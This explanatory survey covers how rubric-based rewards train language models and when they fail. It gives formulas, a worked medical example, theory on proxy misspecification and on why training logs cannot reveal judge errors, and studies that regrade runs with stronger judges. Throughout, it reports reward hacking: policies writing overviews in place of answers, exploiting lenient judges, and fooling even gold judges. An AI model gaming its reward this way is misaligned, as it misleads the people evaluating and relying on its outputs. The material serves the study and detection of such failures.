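# When rubric-based rewards fail, and how to detect it during training

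## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains large language models on tasks that have no answer key. In all reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers, a reward function gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high numbers more likely. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can compute the number by comparing the result with the known one or by running the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method is reliable, but as Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, it works only for tasks whose outcomes a machine can check. A test suite cannot be used to judge, for example, whether a reply to a worried patient is good.

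Two older methods do cover such tasks. In one, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. In the other, a strong language model marks each answer out of ten. Both methods reduce everything that matters about an answer to a single score, and both have known weaknesses. Learned reward models are influenced by length and formatting, and language-model judges tend to give higher marks to long answers and to answers they wrote themselves.

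A rubric splits the judgment of an answer into a list of written criteria, usually specific to one prompt, each with a weight. A language model (the training judge) decides which criteria the answer meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to educational measurement, where rubrics turn tacit standards into criteria that different markers can apply in the same way. Language-model researchers first used rubrics for testing. The most frequent example below is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Using rubrics for training is newer, and it is riskier because the policy (the model being trained) adapts to whatever earns points.

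### From verdicts to one number

In the usual arrangement the judge returns a separate verdict for each criterion, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and a fixed rule adds the verdicts up. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, named this explicit aggregation. With $g_k$ for the verdict on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight, the rubric reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

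The division puts prompts with long rubrics and prompts with short ones on the same scale.

Many rubrics also list faults, which carry negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the answer with the weight of every fault it avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

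Here $g_k = 1$ on a negative criterion means the fault is present. The reward lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 only when the judge finds every positive criterion met and no faults. If a rubric has no negative criteria, the second formula is the same as the first.

Other papers use different conventions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts the penalties, divides by the positive weights alone and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. *MetaRubric* (2026) subtracts a fixed offset before dividing and does not clip, so its reward can be negative. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the need for penalties by phrasing faults as positive criteria ("The response avoids misinformation"). The choice of convention has small effects. Under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, an empty answer earns some reward because it commits no faults. With clipping, another fault does not lower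 the reward of an answer already at zero.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that verifiable rewards are a special case of rubric-based rewards. The rubric has a single criterion of weight 1, and a program judges it by comparing the answer with the known solution, so the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the general case, there are many criteria, someone has to choose their weights, and the verdicts come from a model that can be wrong.

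In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list of criteria with their weights and directly returns one score for the answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested a version with scores from 1 to 10, which they then rescaled. This method avoids the need to tune numerical weights, but it leaves no separate verdicts to inspect. Using a single call to the judge doesn't by itself make aggregation implicit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) puts all criteria into one call, but its aggregation is explicit because it gets one verdict per criterion and sums them.

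### From the reward to the advantage

Most rubric studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers, the rollout group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; rubric studies more often use 8 or 16. Each answer gets its reward $R_i$, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

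$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated within that one group. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

So the policy learns only from differences in reward within a group. Even if all four answers are poor, the best of them gets a positive advantage. If all the answers earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them, and implementations typically add a tiny constant to the denominator (0.0001 in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026)) to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages large when rewards within a group vary little, an effect the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for right-or-wrong tasks.

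### A worked example

In this invented example, a user writes, "I'm 58 and my chest has felt tight for half an hour. What should I do?" The rubric has four criteria.

| Short name | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Tells the user to call emergency services now | 4 |
| Signs | Names at least two further warning signs, such as breathlessness or a cold sweat | 3 |
| Medicines | Suggests having a list of current medicines ready | 2 |
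| Driving | Tells the user to drive to hospital | −1 |

The absolute weights add up to 10. The policy samples four answers, and the judge, for now, makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Call | Signs | Medicines | Driving | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete | met | met | met | avoided | 1.0 | +1.33 |
| B: two lines, "call an ambulance now" | met | missed | missed | avoided | 0.5 | −0.07 |
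| C: long and informative, no call | missed | met | met | avoided | 0.6 | +0.21 |
| D: "drive to the nearest hospital" | missed | missed | missed | present | 0.0 | −1.47 |

Answer B, for instance, earns 4 points for the call and 1 for the fault it avoids, so its reward is 5 out of 10, or 0.5. The group's mean reward is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.356, so B's advantage is (0.5 − 0.525) / 0.356, or about −0.07.

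Training on this group makes B slightly less likely and C slightly more likely, although most people would rather receive B. A decomposition in *CompoWorld* (2026) shows why. Before the division by the standard deviation, an answer's advantage is a sum over criteria. Each criterion contributes its weight times the difference between the answer's own verdict and the share of the group that earned the credit, divided by the total weight. Half the group told the user to call, so B gains 4 × 0.5 = 2 points there. It loses 1.5 on the signs and 1 on the medicines, which half the group included and B did not, and gains 0.25 for not recommending the drive. The total is −0.25, or −0.025 after division by the total weight of 10. Under this formula, a criterion that every answer meets, or that none does, contributes nothing.

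Since all of B's tokens share one advantage, the sentence about the ambulance becomes less likely along with the rest of that answer. *CriPO* (2026) describes this as reward ambiguity. A single summed reward doesn't show which criterion earned it, so training can penalize useful behaviour. Here the group still favours calling on balance, because the advantages of the two answers that contain the call, A and B, sum to +1.26. *CriPO* counts a criterion as suppressed when that sum is negative. But the advantages of the answers that name the warning signs sum to +1.54, so training pushes harder towards naming the signs than towards calling, even though the call has the larger weight.

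The same rubric can also produce the small-spread effect. Suppose three answers meet every positive criterion but tell the user to drive, and the fourth is perfect. The rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and the perfect answer gets an advantage of +1.73. This is larger than A's advantage, even though the perfect answer scored only 0.1 above the next-best answer and A scored 0.4 above.

For a single prompt, the conventions for negative criteria give scores that differ only by a shift and a change of scale. The advantage calculation cancels both, so the choice of convention doesn't affect the advantages unless scores are clipped. Under the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, answer D would score −1/9. Clipping raises that score to zero, which changes the advantages of B and C to −0.16 and +0.16.

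### What the first studies gained

The idea is slightly older than its current name. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used it to train a chatbot when to refuse. They broke the refusal policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judgmental language, and had a grader model estimate the probability of each. They then added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from a conventional reward model, with weights fitted to synthetic comparisons. In a blind evaluation by the team's own researchers, 97.3% of the resulting model's answers were free of disallowed content, and it answered 97.0% of the requests it should have answered. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7%. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 97.1 for the first model and 91.7 for the second,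 but a model trained without any safety data already scored 95.8.

Those rules applied to whole classes of request, but *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a separate list for each of 130,000 instructions, with items weighted by importance from 0 to 100. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, scored each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They added small checking programs for items that a program could check. They then formed pairs of better and worse answers and trained on them with direct preference optimization, a simpler offline method, instead of GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, improved on all five benchmarks, for example from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements an answer satisfies. No other source of feedback in the comparison helped on every benchmark.

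In the same project's initial experiments, some models gamed the reward by giving a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers responded by adding one universal criterion, with the maximum weight, that required a direct reply without off-topic material.

*Rubrics as Rewards* combined prompt-specific rubrics with GRPO. Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, and had stronger OpenAI models write a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. One rubric, for a case of severe acidosis, gives five points for the correct bicarbonate formula, five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and two for interpreting the base deficit. For explicit aggregation, they replaced these point values with four fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important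 ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy for 300 steps, with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Against a policy whose reward was a plain mark out of ten from the same judge, the best rubric version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both are relative gains. The best version used implicit aggregation, although its lead over explicit was modest. In a further experiment the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

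| Source of the training signal | Score on held-out HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Plain mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain seems to come from the reference answer, since a judge given a reference answer but no rubric gets within half a point of rubrics written without a reference answer. The weights helped less than expected, since dropping the importance labels gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric.

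The HealthBench numbers may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. A policy that had learned to write what GPT-4o-mini rates highly would score higher on both, even if its answers were no better. The multiple-choice result is much less open to this objection, but it is also smaller.

Later work has repeated the gain using different judges for training and evaluation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that plain rubric training with a weighted sum raised Qwen3-4B's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, and the 8-billion-parameter version's from 44.0 to 50.4. Writing improved most, with the smaller model's WritingBench score rising from 49.2 to 64.6. MedQA, a medical multiple-choice test, fell by 2.6 points. Training the models to imitate a set of good answers, without reinforcement learning, raised the averages to 45.0 and 49.9, so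 the rubric reward's advantage over imitation was only about half a point.

### Where the reward can part from quality

Reward hacking means that the optimized reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The chest example allows this in several ways, the first of which is an under-specified rubric. Its criteria don't cover length or order, so an answer that mentions the ambulance only after two pages of background scores as well as answer A, however careful the judge is.

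The judge can also apply the rubric incorrectly, which is called judge failure. For example, the signs criterion requires two warning signs, but a judge might credit an answer that gives only one. Random errors of this kind would mostly add noise, but when a judge repeats the same error, training makes the policy produce more of the answers that trigger it. Mahmoud and colleagues observed this with weak judges. They distinguish judge failure from faults in the rubric because a stronger judge does not add missing criteria.

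The weights and the sum can also produce a wrong ranking. Answer C outscored answer B even though every verdict was correct, because 3 and 2 add up to more than 4. The problem may be that the weights don't match the importance of the criteria (weight misspecification), or that adding the scores lets minor points make up for an essential one. Experiments on aggregation try to distinguish these two causes.

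The last opening for failure is that the rubric usually stays fixed while the policy changes during training. Once nearly every sampled answer names two warning signs, the criterion for warning signs no longer separates one answer from another. This is called saturation, and the advantages then depend on whatever variation in scores is left. The policy may also develop habits that no one had in mind when writing the rubric.

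### What a run records

A training run routinely produces a lot of data. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, lists the metrics that the library's GRPO trainer logs: average answer length, the reward from each reward function, the average total reward and its average standard deviation within groups, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The documentation for Swift, another such library, also lists the share of samples whose group has no variation in reward and how often the algorithm's clipping limits an update.

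These are averages. The run also handles the prompts with their rubrics, the full text and reward of every sampled answer, and the probability that the policy gave to each token, which GRPO needs. Explicit aggregation also produces a verdict on every criterion, which implicit aggregation does not. After the training step, only the data that the team chose to save remains. If a team wraps its whole rubric in one reward function, it will see one reward curve, and any verdicts on individual criteria will be lost unless the function writes them to disk.

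*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the true quality of the answer plus a bias term plus random noise. The training log records only the total, so a rising score can come from better answers or from a growing bias. To tell them apart, a team needs evidence from outside the run, most often from a reference judge, which is a stronger model or a panel of models that regrades the same answers and takes no part in the training. The reference judge can also be wrong. The three frontier models on the panel of Mahmoud and colleagues each had an agreement score (macro-F1) of about 79 to 81 out of 100 with human graders in medicine and science, roughly the level at which human graders agree with one another.

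## What theory says about when checklists fail and whether a run can reveal it

Theory can address when optimizing a checklist makes answers worse before anyone trains a model, but the answer depends on assumptions that rubrics only partly meet. Theory also implies that the data from a training run can't reveal that this has happened without knowledge from outside the run.

### Objectives that leave something out

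Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a system that optimizes only some of the things its designer cares about. The designer's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so raising one attribute leaves less for the others. The system receives a proxy objective that omits at least one attribute and rises with each of the rest. It then moves through the feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

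If this process settles at a point, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it a little would free resources for a mentioned attribute and raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

A two-attribute example shows how utility changes during training. Suppose an answer has coverage $c$ (how many relevant facts it includes) and readability $r$, and users value them equally, so utility is $c + r$. The rubric rewards only coverage. The policy has a fixed effort budget, $c^2 + r^2 \le 100$, and neither attribute can be negative. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same kind of budget in a content recommendation example. The policy starts with brief, readable answers and always uses its whole budget.

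| Coverage (the proxy) | Readability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At the start, a small increase in coverage lowers readability by about 0.3 units per unit of coverage gained, which is a good trade. At the peak, the loss is exactly 1 unit per unit gained. By the fifth row it is about 3.4, and the proxy is still rising.

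The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Large changes in any direction must lead to states that are infeasible or undesirable, and the attributes the proxy omits must have room to fall far enough. When the first condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns, meaning that as an attribute grows, the ratio of its marginal utility to its marginal cost (its "sensitivity") shrinks towards zero. The example has diminishing returns, but readability cannot fall below zero, so the total loss is only 2.4 points.

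Without these assumptions, harm may not follow. If the budget were linear, $c + r \le 10$, trading readability for coverage would leave utility at 10. If coverage were also worth twice as much as readability, every such trade would raise utility. A policy whose first answers are worse than the budget allows can also gain coverage without giving up readability, which is probably common early in training.

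The theorem assumes a proxy that keeps rewarding increases in what it measures, but a rubric has a finite number of criteria and a maximum score. If the rubric in the example gave full marks at a coverage of 8, the reward for adding coverage would stop there and utility would end at 14, higher than it began. The damage therefore depends on how much the criteria require and what meeting them displaces. It also depends on which criteria the policy meets first. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that under a weighted sum, the policy can meet easy criteria instead of the one that matters.

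The same model supports revising the objective as training proceeds. Small steps raise true utility if the proxy includes the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity and the optimizer does not waste resources. In the example, this justifies rewarding coverage only up to 7.07. But the designer has to know the sensitivities, and a rubric author usually has only a rough idea of them.

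In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards the tasks that their employer measures. They prove that an optimized system with a fixed budget of effort puts less into the qualities its evaluation misses than the best possible allocation would. A policy can fall short of that ideal while improving at every step. In the table, for example, the row with a coverage of 8 counts as distorted, although its utility is well above the starting value.

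### What makes a proxy hackable

A different approach is to ask whether a proxy could ever mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected rewards under the two functions. With one function as the proxy and the other as the true reward, this means that a change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable.

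Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a fixed reward for each. This has the same form as a rubric with three yes-or-no criteria. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable, because it never ranks two options in the opposite order to their true values. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). The same reversal occurs between answers B and C in the chest example.

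Leaving a room out of the proxy can also be harmless. If all three rooms are worth 1 and the proxy ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms to clean produces a reversal. But a reversal becomes possible once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns an average of 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks it lower even though its true reward is higher.

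Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The argument is simplest if a policy can choose at random, at the start, which of two behaviours to follow. Mixing the best and worst policies in varying proportions then gives a continuous range of expected rewards. Any other policy has the same expected reward as one of these mixtures under the proxy, and as one of them under the true reward. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture between them is better than the policy under one function and worse under the other. Unhackable functions must therefore match each policy to the same mixture. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for any finite set of genuinely different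 policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

This result rules out a rubric that is both simpler than what users want and safe under every possible policy, but it does not show that training will find the bad cases. The definition of hackability counts a reversal between any two policies, even ones that no training run would reach, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem also covers every assignment of probabilities to actions, while a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of them.

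*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. In the coverage example, the decline from 14.14 to 12.4 would not count as hacking, but the final 10.0 would. A team that looks for the peak in true reward will therefore date the onset of hacking much earlier than one that waits for the policy to become worse than its starting point.

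### Errors among the best answers

Some errors in a reward matter much more than others. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the proxy reward as a function $f$ of an answer's true quality. Quality here is the probability that the answer beats a random answer from the starting model, so the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The paper assumes that $f$ only rearranges the answers, without changing the overall distribution of scores.

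Training maximizes the proxy minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score $s$:

$$\omega(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

Let $g(s)$ be the true quality of the answers with proxy score $s$, so that $g$ is the inverse of $f$. The policy's win rate against the starting model is then the weighted average

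$$\int_0^1 g(s)\,\omega(s)\,ds$$

The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so this comparison holds the amount of optimization fixed while the errors vary. With $\beta = 0.1$, answers at the top of the proxy's range get about 22,000 times the weight of answers at the bottom. Putting numbers into the formula gives these win rates:

| $\beta$ | KL | Perfect ranking | Lowest tenth reversed | Top tenth reversed | Top half reversed |
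|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.766 | 0.631 |
| 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.595 |
| 0.03 | 2.51 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.924 | 0.530 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.510 |

Errors among the worst answers have almost no effect on the win rate. Errors among the best answers make it rise and then fall, and the size of the fall depends on how much of the top is misranked. If the proxy reverses the order of the best tenth of answers, the win rate tends towards 0.9, still far above its starting value of 0.5. The policy loses all its gains only when the proxy reverses the whole top half.

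The theorem's assumptions fit rubrics imperfectly. It assumes the proxy is a function of quality, so two equally good answers must get the same score, but a training judge may score one higher for its phrasing. Rubrics also produce many ties, which the theorem excludes. A tie among the top answers does less harm than a reversal. For example, if full marks go only to the best tenth of the starting model's answers, strong optimization spreads over that tenth and the win rate approaches 0.95.

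To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and then improve it. The model looked at a pair of good answers, identified what distinguished them, and turned the difference into new or revised criteria. In the repeated version, each round used the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. The researchers varied the quality of the answers in the pairs, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, and had GPT-4.1 compare the results with answers from Qwen3-8B. These are the results for health prompts:

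| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy on pairs of better answers | Accuracy on pairs of weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from a stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

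Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers is better, measured on 1,000 training prompts. Ties count as errors, so 40% is not worse than guessing. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on single-pair rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the repeatedly refined rubrics kept their gains much longer.

The results fit the theory, but they do not show that accuracy at the top of the range caused the improvement in the policies. The last rubric was slightly less accurate than the one before it on the better answers, yet it trained the better policy. Refinement also changed accuracy on the weaker answers. Since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, the HealthBench scores are the more independent evidence.

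### The curve that rises, peaks and falls

The pattern itself has an older source. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward. It rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score continued to climb. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

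$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty above) are constants for a given proxy. The peak is at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. A training log contains the KL divergence, but estimating these constants takes gold scores, so the log alone does not show where the peak is.

Gao and colleagues also considered a proxy equal to true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, expected quality rises steadily with the proxy. The fall in quality they observed therefore needs another explanation, such as errors that become more common in the answers training favours.

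More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain from optimizing a proxy reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons used to build the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Beyond a divergence of about $\log M$, further optimization brings no more gain and risks over-optimizing. A rubric that someone writes directly has no obvious $M$, so a team can't use the formula to decide when to stop a rubric run.

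Studies with rubrics have since found the same curve. In the medical run of *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge's score on unfamiliar prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak training judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. But with a strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

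Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for the turning point. They studied a fixed automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the check accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the check accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Under idealized training that follows the exact gradient, the reward $p$ never falls. Correctness falls whenever

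$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mark rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. In small simulations with the same check throughout, the outcome depended on the starting point. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose during training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A team that knew $q$ could see this coming, but the run records only $p$.

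### Two worlds with the same log

Could a sufficiently clever analysis recover $q$ from everything else in the log? Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee it. Their premises are these:

- Every possible answer is either correct or incorrect, and this does not change during training.
- The check is fixed, gives a yes-or-no verdict, and accepts every correct answer. Its only errors are wrong answers that it accepts.
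- The record is generous. It contains all prompts, sampled answers and verdicts, the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything that can be calculated from them.
- Neither training nor monitoring receives any information about correctness except the verdicts.
- Any assignment of correctness that is compatible with the verdicts could be the true one.

In a hypothetical example, a patient asks about a dose, and the judge accepts any plausible number because it has no dosage table.

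| Answer | Verdict | Share at the start | Share at the end | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 5 mg" | accepted | 40% | 15% | correct | wrong |
| "Take 10 mg" | accepted | 30% | 80% | wrong | correct |
| No dose given | rejected | 30% | 5% | wrong | wrong |

The reward rises from 70% to 95% in both worlds, but correctness falls from 40% to 15% in World 1 and rises from 30% to 80% in World 2.

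The two runs produce identical logs, which the proof shows one step at a time. Both runs start from the same policy. With the same random choices, they sample the same prompt and the same answers. The judge has no access to the truth, so it gives the same verdicts, and the update is also the same. The next step therefore starts from identical policies and logs, and so on to the end of the run. Logging more quantities does not help, because they all depend only on the policy and the verdicts.

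Three limits follow. First, a monitor that uses only the log has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, because it raises its alarm exactly as often in World 1 as in a possible world where both doses are acceptable. Second, knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not identify them, because different answers are wrong in Worlds 1 and 2. For any accepted answer, a monitor's label is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Third, no automatic correction based on the log can guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct answers, because an update that makes the wrong dose rarer in World 1 makes the right dose rarer in World 2. This applies to a KL penalty too, since it limits how far the policy moves without indicating which direction is better.

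### Which premises hold for rubrics

The premise that the judge accepts every correct answer is false for rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with the majority vote of their reference panel and found that it wrongly credited criteria in 10.3% of medical verdicts and wrongly denied them in 6.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy verifiers, concludes that rubric judges fail mostly by wrongly accepting, so the errors that the premise rules out are the less common kind. The limits also hold without this premise. Moya and colleagues note that allowing wrongly rejected answers only adds to the possible worlds, and the indistinguishable ones are still among them.

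A rubric reward is also a weighted sum instead of a single verdict. The proof that the log cannot reveal whether answers are correct should still apply, since it needs only a reward that someone can calculate without knowing the truth. One can apply it to each criterion separately, using two worlds that differ on whether the credited answers really meet that criterion. One can also apply it to the whole rubric, taking "correct" to mean good overall. Even flawless verdicts on every criterion then don't establish whether high-scoring answers are good, because they don't cover what the rubric omits.

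The last premise, that any compatible assignment could be true, fits rubrics worst, because people who read the log can rule out some assignments from what they already know. If a criterion asks for two warning signs and a credited answer names only one, a reader who understands the words can see the mistake without new data. In the theorem's terms, that understanding is outside knowledge. So saved answers are still useful, but their value depends on what the reader knows.

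For the same reason, a warning signal calculated from the run can work on particular tasks, as Mahmoud and colleagues report for one based on the policy's own probabilities. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds in every possible world. But no amount of data from the run can validate such a signal, so someone has to compare it with outside grades.

### What outside information adds

The most direct remedy is to audit a sample of answers to see whether they are correct. Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right. After training with GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers during training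 and used the labels to correct the updates, 95.2% of test answers were correct. Auditing all accepted answers raised this to 97.2%.

Detecting a failure takes far fewer labels than correcting it. If a team audits 100 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a serious problem from a minor one, but not to track small changes between checkpoints.

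Unlike the digit task, most rubric tasks have no exact answers, so the audit has to come from experts or from a reference judge, whose errors may overlap with those of the training judge. Where both judges make the same mistake, the two-worlds argument applies again, this time to a log that includes the reference judge's verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* describes one such case, an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the gold judge. A reference judge is therefore most useful when it has information that the training judge lacks, such as a verified reference answer or a dosage table.

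## Training runs graded a second time by stronger judges

Grading a run again with a reference judge can isolate judge failure because the prompts, answers, rubric and aggregation formula stay the same and only the model giving the verdicts changes. Any gap between the two scores therefore comes from the judges. A gap at one point in a run may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but if the gap widens during training, the policy is probably getting credit for criteria it does not meet. This comparison cannot show what the rubric leaves out, because both judges use the same rubric. Finding those omissions requires judges who do not see the rubric.

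### Two training judges and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published the most detailed study of this kind in May 2026. They took prompts from four public collections of medical and scientific questions, and rubrics from RubricHub, a dataset of machine-generated rubrics. The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria in a sample of 500 prompts. They used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts for training, and held back 1,391 medical and 2,201 science prompts for testing.

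The main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the data for five passes and wrote 16 answers to each prompt on each pass. In each domain, one run used a weak training judge and another used a strong one, with all other settings identical. The researchers also repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the policy.

The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three models from different companies. To choose the training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidates grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts per domain, and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority vote.

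| Candidate | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

The weak judge is a realistic choice because Gunjal and colleagues used the same model for training. Model size did not reliably predict accuracy. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model agreed with the panel far more often than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

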